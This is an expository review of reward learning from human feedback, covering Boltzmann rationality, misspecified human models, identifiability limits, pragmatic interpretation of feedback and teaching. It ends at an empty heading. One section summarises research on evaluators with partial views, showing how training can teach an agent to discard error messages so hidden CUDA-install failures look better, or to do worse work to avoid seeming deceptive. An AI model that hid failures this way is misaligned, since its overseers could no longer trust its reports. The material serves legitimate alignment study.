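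A simple way to account for gaps in an annotator's knowledge is to use a lower β where she knows less. Suppose she values an accurate answer 3 units above an inaccurate one. She picks the accurate answer 95% of the time in history, which she knows well, but can only guess in chemistry. Over equal numbers of questions from each subject, she picks the accurate answer about 73% of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that she values accuracy at only about 1 unit. If the learner sets β to zero for chemistry, it ignores her guesses and recovers the 3 units. This works only if she guesses at random. If she picks whichever chemistry answer sounds more confident, the learner must model her beliefs as well as her reliability.

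Some people don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before finding that he enjoys thrillers most. The recommender sees what he watches but not how much he enjoys it. What it can infer about his tastes depends on how he learns them.

In one case, the only assumption is that the user is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average gap between his choices and the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The recommender can then learn his favourite simply by predicting that whatever he chose last is best. In the simplest setting, where his choices don't affect which options he has later, the recommender's total loss exceeds his by at most 1 unit. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how large his rewards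 are. Once he settles on thrillers, for example, his choices no longer show whether he ranks comedies second or last.

In the other case, the user makes Boltzmann choices based on his current estimates of how much he enjoys each genre, and these estimates converge to the true values. He keeps choosing every genre some of the time, so the recommender can learn from how often he picks each one. If he ends up watching thrillers 70% of the time, dramas 20% and comedies 10%, then with β = 1 a thriller is worth ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25, more to him than a drama, and a drama about 0.69 more than a comedy. However, a recommender that treated a no-regret learner as a Boltzmann one would infer preferences from choices he made only to explore.

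### When the human model is slightly wrong

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) compare the error in the human model with the error in the inferred reward. They measure the first by the KL divergence between the behaviour the learner assumes and the person's real behaviour, and the second by the squared distance between the inferred and true values of θ, the numbers that specify the reward function.

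Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, as with the force on a joystick, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 value high numbers. People with θ near 0 value low ones, but they also hugely overrate a tiny interval around 1, which is so narrow that overrating it barely changes their overall behaviour. If the learner sees only that someone picked 1, it infers that θ is near 1, although the people most likely to pick exactly that number have θ near 0.

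Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. Their second result excludes them by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising θ makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. At the true θ, the assumed model fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect model would, and the gap is exactly the KL divergence. Choosing a different θ can't improve the fit by more than that gap. But if the best-fitting θ is a distance d from the true one, the fit at the true θ must be worse by at least cd²/2, so d² can't exceed 2/c times the divergence. For example, with c = 0.2 and a divergence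 of 0.01, the inferred θ is within about 0.32 of the truth. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error takes a fourfold reduction in the divergence.

The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so someone who goes up could have either a low or a high θ.

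In their experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Some simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and chose a nearby prize worth 1 over a more distant one worth 3. Others underestimated how often their moves would take them in an unintended direction. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its error shrank as the researchers mixed in more of a model trained to imitate the players.

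This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number in the reward function. The researchers also improved the human model by moving it directly towards the players' recorded behaviour, whereas someone who refines a model from psychological theory can't be sure of moving it in the right direction.

### Which errors are harmless

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, using a model of how people's behaviour depends on their rewards. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which kinds of error in this human model matter, regardless of their size. They assume unlimited data, so the learner finds a reward function that, under its human model, would produce exactly the observed behaviour. An error in the model is harmless if this function is always equivalent to the true one. Under their strict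 standard of equivalence, both functions must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. Under their looser standard, the functions only have to agree on which ways are best.

They prove that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with a different but equivalent reward function. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 and the person's real β is 2. The person behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, so the error is harmless even under the strict standard.

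This shows that the size of an error in the human model can be a poor guide to its effect on the learned rewards. People with β = 1 and β = 5 behave very differently, yet confusing them changes only the scale of the rewards. But this holds only if a single β describes all of a person's feedback. If she judges short texts carefully and long ones carelessly, a learner that assumes a constant β will underestimate the differences between long texts. And with limited data, a β that is too high makes the learner overconfident, as in the two-summary example.

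If a learner assumes that people always choose perfectly, two reward functions that agree on the best behaviour predict identical behaviour, so no departure from the prediction is harmless. The Boltzmann model allows more error. Under the looser standard, it is reliable for anyone who takes each available action at least some of the time and whose most likely action in each situation is the best one, whatever pattern the rest of their behaviour follows. This guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner observed the person, and a reward function that is equivalent there may lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

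People often don't meet this condition. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone who wants to finish a report may therefore put it off on most days, so the action she is most likely to take is not the one she considers best. They also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

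Researchers have tried to build such biases into the human model by hand. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the human model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. Rohin Shah and colleagues found it difficult in practice to learn the biases from data instead, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's biases from her values.

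### Shah and Demski on the Boltzmann model

In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah suggested that the Boltzmann model succeeds mainly because it makes feedback uncertain. He argued that a useful model of humans should make better actions more likely while leaving some chance of every other action, and that almost any such model ends up as the Boltzmann model or something equivalent. He concluded that adding uncertainty may often be enough, and doubted that a system needs Demski's full set of criteria.

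The experiments on loss functions partly support him. The logistic loss corresponds to Boltzmann choices and the sigmoid loss doesn't, yet the sigmoid loss did at least as well. The exact formula therefore seems to matter less than treating each label as uncertain.

Demski agreed that the model works well for current systems, but objected that it must treat the most likely action as the best one. He expects it to fail badly in situations where errors are more common than correct actions. Psychologists who study heuristics and biases have documented such situations in detail.

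A well-known puzzle shows how this could happen. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Suppose reviewers want the right answer, but 60% of them mistakenly prefer "10 cents". With β = 1, the best-fitting model gives "10 cents" a reward 0.41 higher than "5 cents". Any other positive β changes the size of that difference but not its direction. If the learner compares the hypothesis that people value "10 cents" more by 0.41 with the hypothesis that they value "5 cents" more by the same amount, ten votes split six to four favour the first by 2.25:1, and a thousand votes split in the same proportion favour it by about 10³⁵:1. With more feedback, the learner therefore becomes almost certain that people want the wrong answer.

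Shah replied that a trained system needn't end up with the human model used to train it. He argued that Stiennon and colleagues' method, which relies on the Boltzmann model, could train a language model to interpret instructions much more carefully than a system applying the Boltzmann formula would. The remaining problem would be whether the network had learned the intended concept.

This works only if people can recognise careful interpretation. In the bat-and-ball case they often can, since most people who see the sum worked out, with a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05, will accept the right answer. Their feedback could therefore train a system to show its working and correct reviewers' mistakes. But if reviewers still prefer the wrong answer after reading the explanation, training with the Boltzmann model will teach the system to agree with them, and the resulting interpreter will have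 the same fault.

Demski also doubted that any fixed way of interpreting feedback would keep working as systems become more capable. Shah agreed that a fixed interpretation would eventually break down, but expected it to work for systems well beyond human ability, and preferred to find and repair failures along the way. Demski answered that a system might be more capable than its developers had estimated, and that checks designed for a weaker system might then miss the failure.

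## What feedback leaves undetermined

Random errors average out as feedback accumulates. Other uncertainty remains however much feedback a learner collects, because several reward functions would lead to the same feedback. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of feedback if an unlimited amount of it would be enough to determine the function. Identifiability can fail because the learner doesn't know how a person's choices relate to her values, because the feedback contains too little information, or because the person sees only part of what she is judging.

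### Separating values from irrationality

When reviewers prefer "10 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, a learner has to decide whether they value that answer or are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't answer such questions from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The learner observes only the behaviour, p(R).

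Suppose a reviewer wants accurate answers but picks confident-sounding ones when she is in a hurry. Her choices also fit these readings:

- She values exactly what she picks, and she chooses perfectly.
- She dislikes everything she picks, and she always makes the worst choice.
- She values nothing, and her choices follow a fixed pattern whatever the answers are worth.

The learner can model the person as a perfect chooser by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. It can also model her as a perfectly wrong chooser by reversing the sign of that reward function and making the planner seek the lowest reward. A planner that ignores rewards produces the observed behaviour from any reward function, which proves the general theorem that every reward function fits every possible record of behaviour.

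The theorem holds even if the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer adds nothing. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is also behaviour. If she says "I picked that by mistake", the learner has to assume that such remarks are usually sincere and accurate before it can use them.

Preferring the simplest reading does not rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so the behaviour never needs a much longer program than any pair that fits it. Each degenerate reading takes only a short extra step to build from the behaviour, so the degenerate readings are always among the simplest that fit.

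The reasonable reading must also specify the biases, such as how much more the reviewer favours confident answers when in a hurry. If this takes 20 extra bits, and the prior probability of a reading halves with each bit, then the degenerate reading starts out about a million times more probable. No feedback can change those odds, because both readings predict the same feedback.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable reading is more complex. They point out that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Even if the reasonable reading were the simplest, simplicity wouldn't be enough to rule out its exact opposite, which would be almost as simple because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes one short step. These arguments assume a programming language in which such steps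 are short.

### Assumptions from outside the data

People routinely recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and propose building some into the learner. In the bat-and-ball problem, one such assumption would be that the answer people accept after seeing the sum worked out is better evidence of what they want than their first answer. The learner can observe that people changed their minds, but it has to assume that the change was an improvement.

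In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a learner can discover about biases given a few such assumptions. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grid worlds. They trained a neural network to model the planner, which is how a person acts under any given reward function, and then searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour.

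The learner was built on the assumption that people plan the same way across similar tasks. One version was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. Another was given no rewards, but its network started out as a near-optimal planner. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an agent earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person.

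| Planner | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, with most rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither advantage | 2.6% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |

The 2.6% is to be expected from the theorem, since nothing kept the learner from degenerate readings. With either extra assumption, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong planner. But all these versions used a neural network that could plan only approximately. For people who were biased but showed no random variation, an exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect choices recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward, more than the learned planners in every case. The same planner recovered only 8.7% for an unbiased person who made Boltzmann choices. Learning the biases was therefore safer across different kinds of people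 but less accurate where a simple assumption was nearly right.

A bias can even make feedback more informative if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell from her choice which one she values more.

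### What each kind of feedback can distinguish

Even with the right model of the human, feedback cannot distinguish some reward functions from each other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones for several kinds of feedback. It assumes unlimited feedback and an agent that earns reward at each step of an episode.

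| Feedback | Differences between reward functions that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Anything that leaves the best actions unchanged |
| Boltzmann demonstrations | When reward arrives; how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole episodes | When reward arrives; a constant added to every episode |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | When reward arrives; a constant added to every episode; the overall scale; sometimes the relative size of differences |

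Some of these differences don't matter. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 5 for delivering a cup. Another does the same, but also adds 1 whenever the robot picks the cup up and subtracts 1 whenever it puts the cup down. If every episode ends with the cup put down, both functions give each episode the same total, so the same behaviour is best under both. Skalse and colleagues ask whether all the reward functions that fit the feedback would lead to the same decision in the intended use. If they would, the learner doesn't need to identify the correct one.

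The last two rows show that an agent can learn more from feedback with errors than from feedback without them, because the rate of Boltzmann errors depends on the strength of the preference. Suppose a good outcome is worth 3, a bad one 0, and a middling one either 1 or 2. A reviewer who never errs ranks the three in the same order in both cases. But the agent may have to choose between a certain middling outcome and an even chance of the good or the bad one, which is worth 1.5 on average. It should take the middling outcome if that is worth 2 and gamble if it is worth 1. A Boltzmann reviewer would pick the good outcome over the middling one 73% of the time if the middling one is worth 2 and 88% if it is worth 1, so the agent can infer the value from her error rate. If she instead made mistakes 10% of the time on every pair, her choices would reveal only the order.

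Problems also arise when an agent learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. Suppose an action leads to result X or result Y with equal probability, and demonstrations show that it is worth 1 on average. The rewards for X and Y could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 100 and −98. In a new environment where X happens 90% of the time, the same action would be worth 1.8, 0.2 or 80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred value of an action can be anything if its results have different probabilities in the new environment. Boltzmann comparisons between episodes ending in X and episodes ending in Y would remove this ambiguity, provided both can occur where people give the feedback.

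Combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each shows a difference that the other doesn't. But within a single environment, most kinds have similar gaps. Skalse and colleagues suggest that feedback from several environments could reduce the ambiguity further.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The results so far assume that people see what they are judging. But a person who rates an AI agent's work may see only its final report or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what training on such ratings produces. In the paper's model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then makes a Boltzmann choice based on expected value under that belief. If the learner assumes that she saw everything, it learns how good each episode looks to her.

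In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can discard error messages by adding an option to its command. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid a failure. Suppose she considers these two possibilities equally likely.

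| What happened | Real value | How it looks from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure is worse than an open one but looks better to the evaluator. If the installation succeeds half the time, open logging is worth 3.5 on average and looks worth 3.5. Discarding errors is worth 3.0 but looks worth 4.5, so training teaches the agent to discard them unless the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. More ratings don't help, because each one accurately reflects what she believes. The agent doesn't need to intend to mislead her, since training reinforces whatever looks better.

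A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different failure. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The best course is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator now values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with open logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, so that it doesn't appear to be hiding a failure.

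Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more than she would under the best policy, and the second overjustification, where the agent does worse work to be underestimated less. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that training leads to must show at least one of these failures if it isn't truly best. The argument also applies to DPO.

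### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct for some of this. It can treat her −2 as an average over two possible episodes, one in which the agent stopped and one in which it hid a failure, and look for rewards that explain all her ratings together. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, and training with the correct belief model found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback in that case did not determine which policy was best.

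The remaining failure was the CUDA case with even odds. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, her ratings are consistent with values of 11 and 11, but also with 1 for a success with open logging and 21 for a success with errors discarded. A learner that settles on the second pair will discard errors even though its model of her beliefs is correct. In general, her ratings cannot distinguish two reward functions if the difference between them has the same average under every belief she might form.

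Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred values. But the belief model is hard to specify, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a complex task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. An evaluator's rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

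Suppose a rater gives a valid piece of code a 2 because she misses its vulnerability. If she never notices a vulnerability in any sample, her ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. But suppose she notices the vulnerability in a second valid sample and rates that sample −3. A learner with a record of what she noticed in each sample can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her. It can then infer that the first sample is worth −3 by her own standards, although she rated it 2 and may never learn of its vulnerability.

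Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible episode can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator believed she saw. This condition requires her to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time. Knowledge about her values can replace some of the feedback. In one of their examples, the learner can work out how much a child likes four features, such as scariness and moral lessons, from the child's ratings of four stories. Three stories are enough if the learner already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

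The learner doesn't need the exact belief model either. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of AI models. A capable model would represent what happened, and a second would represent what a person would believe happened, perhaps because it is an earlier version or is instructed to think like a typical evaluator. Developers would fit rewards to people's ratings using the second model's representations, then apply those rewards to the first model's. The proposal is untested, and its weakest point is the assumption that the second model's representations would leave out the same things people miss.

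### Asking a better question

When several hypotheses fit the feedback so far, the learner can look for a question on which their predictions differ. Suppose two hypotheses about a reviewer are equally likely. If one predicts that she will pick answer A with 90% probability and the other with 10%, her choice provides an average of 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is right. If they predict 60% and 40%, it provides 0.03 bits. If both predict 90%, it provides none. Active learning methods choose each question to maximise this expected information.

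*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this approach to fill in what people leave out when they teach a robot. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then learns something misleading about people, and a standard active learner uses its first questions to undo the mistake.

The method starts from an earlier technique that detects which features the demonstrations taught poorly. It keeps what the robot inferred about the well-taught features and discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones. It also sets the importance of features that a language model labels irrelevant close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so the most informative questions are about them. The robot can also tell the person which features to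 focus on.

In simulations, the targeted questions led to 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after 5 questions and 11.3% more after 10, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8% after 4 questions, came in a task where the robot carried a utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

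Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer 10 questions for each of two tasks, with and without the targeting and the explanations. Targeting and explanations each improved the rewards the robot learned, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also reduced the workload participants reported. However, the researchers gave the method the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test how well it works with real people when detection is wrong. In simulations, misclassifying a well-taught feature as neglected made the method discard good information, which it then needed further questions to recover.

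In simulations with one neglected feature, however, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because a person who considers only that feature reveals nothing about how to weigh it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the neglected feature.

Better questions can't separate hypotheses that predict the same answer to every possible question, as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate readings do. They can help when an evaluator's view is limited, but only if they show her more. In the CUDA case, another comparison of logs wouldn't help, but seeing the full commands would let her distinguish the two kinds of success. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few demanding evaluations of the full record with many easier ones.

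### Acting cautiously

If asking is impossible or impractical, the learner can choose an action that is acceptable under every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. Suppose that in the CUDA case the learner has determined every value except those of the two kinds of success. The table gives the average value of each policy under three hypotheses that fit the evaluator's ratings equally well.

| Success with open logging / with errors discarded | Log openly | Discard errors | Stop after the drivers |
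|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 11 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1 / 21 | −1.5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 21 / 1 | 8.5 | −2.0 | 1 |

Stopping has the best worst case, but it falls short of the best policy by 2.5 if the first hypothesis is true and by more under the others. Showing the evaluator the full record is therefore better whenever it settles which hypothesis is true and loses less than 2.5. The result also depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. If it had left out the third, discarding errors would have had the best worst case, at 3.0, and a learner following the cautious rule would have chosen the behaviour the evaluator dislikes. Lang and colleagues leave the design of learners that act conservatively in such cases to future work.

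Caution helps least when almost any reward function could be true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that in this case every policy risks at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the learner has no idea which. Pressing the wrong one earns 2 less than pressing the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. To do better, the learner needs some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their values, and being cautious doesn't show which assumption to make.

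## Reading feedback as an attempt to communicate

A learner could assume that people who give feedback are trying to be understood. Someone who corrects a system usually knows that it will learn from her, so her choice of words is itself evidence of what she means. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, her sentence is literally true even if she ate them all, but listeners conclude that some are left because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call what the words themselves say the literal meaning, and inferences like this one pragmatic.

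### Wentworth's communication prior

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this assumption into a formula, which he calls a communication prior. In a version of his example, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, and Bob has to work out which object she has. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is red", "My object is round" or "My object is blue". Both know the rules, and Bob starts out thinking the three objects are equally likely.

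Suppose Alice sends Bob the message "My object is red". Taken literally, this rules out the square and leaves the triangle and the circle at 50% each. But if she had the circle, she could have identified it by sending "My object is round". Bob can therefore conclude that she has the triangle.

In the formula, X is the object, M is the claim that the message makes, and "M" in quotation marks is the fact that Alice sent it. Bob's literal reading applies Bayes' rule to the claim:

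P₀(X | "M") = P(M | X) × P(X) / P(M).

He then takes into account that Alice chose the message that would make his literal reading as favourable as possible to the right object:

P₁(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises P₀(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M"),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Message | Literal reading | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is red" | Triangle 50%, circle 50% | Triangle 100% |
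| "My object is round" | Circle 100% | Circle 100% |
| "My object is blue" | Square 100% | Square 100% |

Alice may also have anticipated this update, so Bob can repeat the step with P₁ in place of P₀ in the middle factor. The last factor stays P₀, so that he counts the literal content only once. Here the second round changes nothing, so the calculation has reached a fixed point, which satisfies

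P(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises P(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M").

Other fixed points can satisfy the same condition. Suppose the objects are a large red ball and a small red ball, and the only messages are "red" and "round", which are true of both. If Alice and Bob both use "red" for the large ball and "round" for the small one, the condition holds. It also holds if they both use the words the other way round, or if Bob stays at 50% on each ball whatever Alice sends. If Alice follows one convention and Bob the other, he is wrong every time. Bob therefore can't work out from the condition alone which convention Alice is using. Wentworth chooses the fixed point that Bob reaches by starting from the literal reading, which here leaves him at 50%.

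Wentworth acknowledges that people don't reliably think through many layers of implication, and he would replace the perfect speaker with a rough model of how people choose their words. Cognitive scientists have a model of this kind, called Rational Speech Acts (RSA), which Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, apply to learning rewards. In its standard form, a speaker picks each message with a probability proportional to

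(the literal listener's probability for the right meaning)^β,

where β plays the same role as in the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, an Alice who has the circle says "red" a third of the time, so hearing "red" makes Bob 75% sure of the triangle. With β = 3 he is 90% sure, and as β grows he approaches the certainty of Wentworth's example.

The same calculation applies to the reviewer who writes "this is weird" beside a summary. Suppose "weird" could mean unusual or bad, "bad" could only mean bad, and she has no clearer word for unusual. With β = 1, her choice of "weird" makes it 75% likely that she meant unusual. But if she is too polite to call anyone's work bad, she would write "weird" in both cases, and the probability is 50%. A pragmatic reading therefore depends on which other words the learner thinks she would have been willing to use.

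### People who mean to teach

Demonstrations can also carry a message. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. Their model of a teacher resembles the RSA speaker. The teacher prefers demonstrations from which an observer would infer the right reward function, even if the observer assumes that she is only doing the task. Similarly, someone teaching the idea of even numbers would give 2, 18 and 202 as examples rather than 2, 2 and 2, which are also correct but suggest that the idea is "the number 2".

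In one experiment, 58 people moved around a grid with tiles in three colours. They all knew which colours were safe and which lost them 2 points. One group just collected points. The other group also knew that someone would watch their route and then try a different grid, and that they would receive the watcher's points as a bonus. Those showing the task took detours over safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked in loops. On average, they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

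Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the rewards better from the routes of people who were showing how to do the task. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching without modelling the teacher's intentions.

Sumers and colleagues tested what a learner gains by modelling the people who give it feedback. They had 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms whose value depended on colour and pattern. For each tourist, the guide chose either an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. The guide could see the tourist's first patch of mushrooms and knew how many unseen patches the tourist would visit afterwards (none, one or three). Guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist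 would visit only the first patch, and descriptions when there were more.

The researchers then compared ways of interpreting the 2,772 messages. When a message names a mushroom, the literal listener takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. If the message is a description, the literal listener believes it and infers nothing more. The pragmatic listeners infer which rewards would have led a helpful guide to choose that message. The table shows the average reward each listener would earn in new patches.

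| Listener | Reward in new patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide considered one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide considered four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

The last listener can infer how far ahead the guide was thinking, because an instruction suggests she had only the current patch in mind, while a description suggests she was thinking about later ones. It did slightly better than the listener that was given the real number, presumably because the guides didn't plan exactly as the model predicted. The guides also often chose a true description where the model predicted an exaggerated one that would have earned the tourist more. Most of the gain over the literal listener came from instructions. The researchers set β to the value that worked best on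 these same messages, which may overstate how well the two best listeners perform.

### Which mistake costs more

A learner often can't tell whether someone is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she simply does the task, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that would inform a robot that assumes she is literal. They ask whether it does more harm to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

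In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It watches someone walk to a goal. If grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first and the robot sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/3. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden. The next table gives the average Brier penalty (squared error) for each combination.

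| Person | Robot's assumption | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

A robot that takes a teacher's feedback literally will be less certain than it should be, but its best guess will still be right. A robot can become certain of something false, however, if it assumes a person is teaching when they aren't.

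Milli and Dragan prove that this order, apart from possible ties, holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

- With a pedagogic person, the robot that assumes she is pedagogic does at least as well as the literal robot, because it responds in the best possible way to her behaviour.
- With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because her behaviour is by definition an improvement for that robot.
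- With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the other, because it responds in the best possible way to her.

The best assumption for the robot to make also depends on how common each kind of person is, so the theorem doesn't mean that it should always take people literally. In the grass example, assuming that people are pedagogic gives the lower average penalty if more than 60% of them are.

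The case for the literal robot was stronger with real people. Milli and Dragan used the routes from the tile experiment and had each robot guess which of the eight possible reward functions was true. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did much worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers had already tuned the pedagogic robot's model of teaching to match people's demonstrations, so the model wasn't crude.

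Part of the explanation is that the model of literal behaviour fitted about 30% of the would-be teachers better than the model of teaching did. In simulations, this mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. That drop is too small to put the literal robot ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicts people better doesn't always fix this. In an example adapted from Milli and Dragan, three reviewers like a summary and write "great", "great" and "interesting", while six dislike it and write "interesting" twice and "poor" four times. An accurate model predicts that critics write "interesting" a third of the time and "poor" two thirds of the time. A worse model reverses these proportions. Both models correctly attribute "great" to admirers and "poor" to critics, so they can differ only on "interesting",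 which critics wrote in two cases out of three. If the learner assumes at first that a reviewer is equally likely to be a critic or an admirer, the accurate model gives a 50% chance that a critic wrote "interesting", and the worse model gives the correct 67%. The accurate model would also have given 67% if the learner had known that there were twice as many critics as admirers. Errors in different parts of a learner can cancel out, so correcting only one of them can make its conclusions worse.

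These results are compatible with the mushroom experiment, where every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, because "literal" means different things in the two studies. The literal robot still works out which rewards would explain a person's actions, whereas the literal tourist learns from an instruction only which mushroom to take. The guides in the mushroom experiment also knew that their job was to help. Together, the studies support inferring the reasons for feedback, but not assuming that everyone who gives it is a skilled teacher.

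### Language models as listeners

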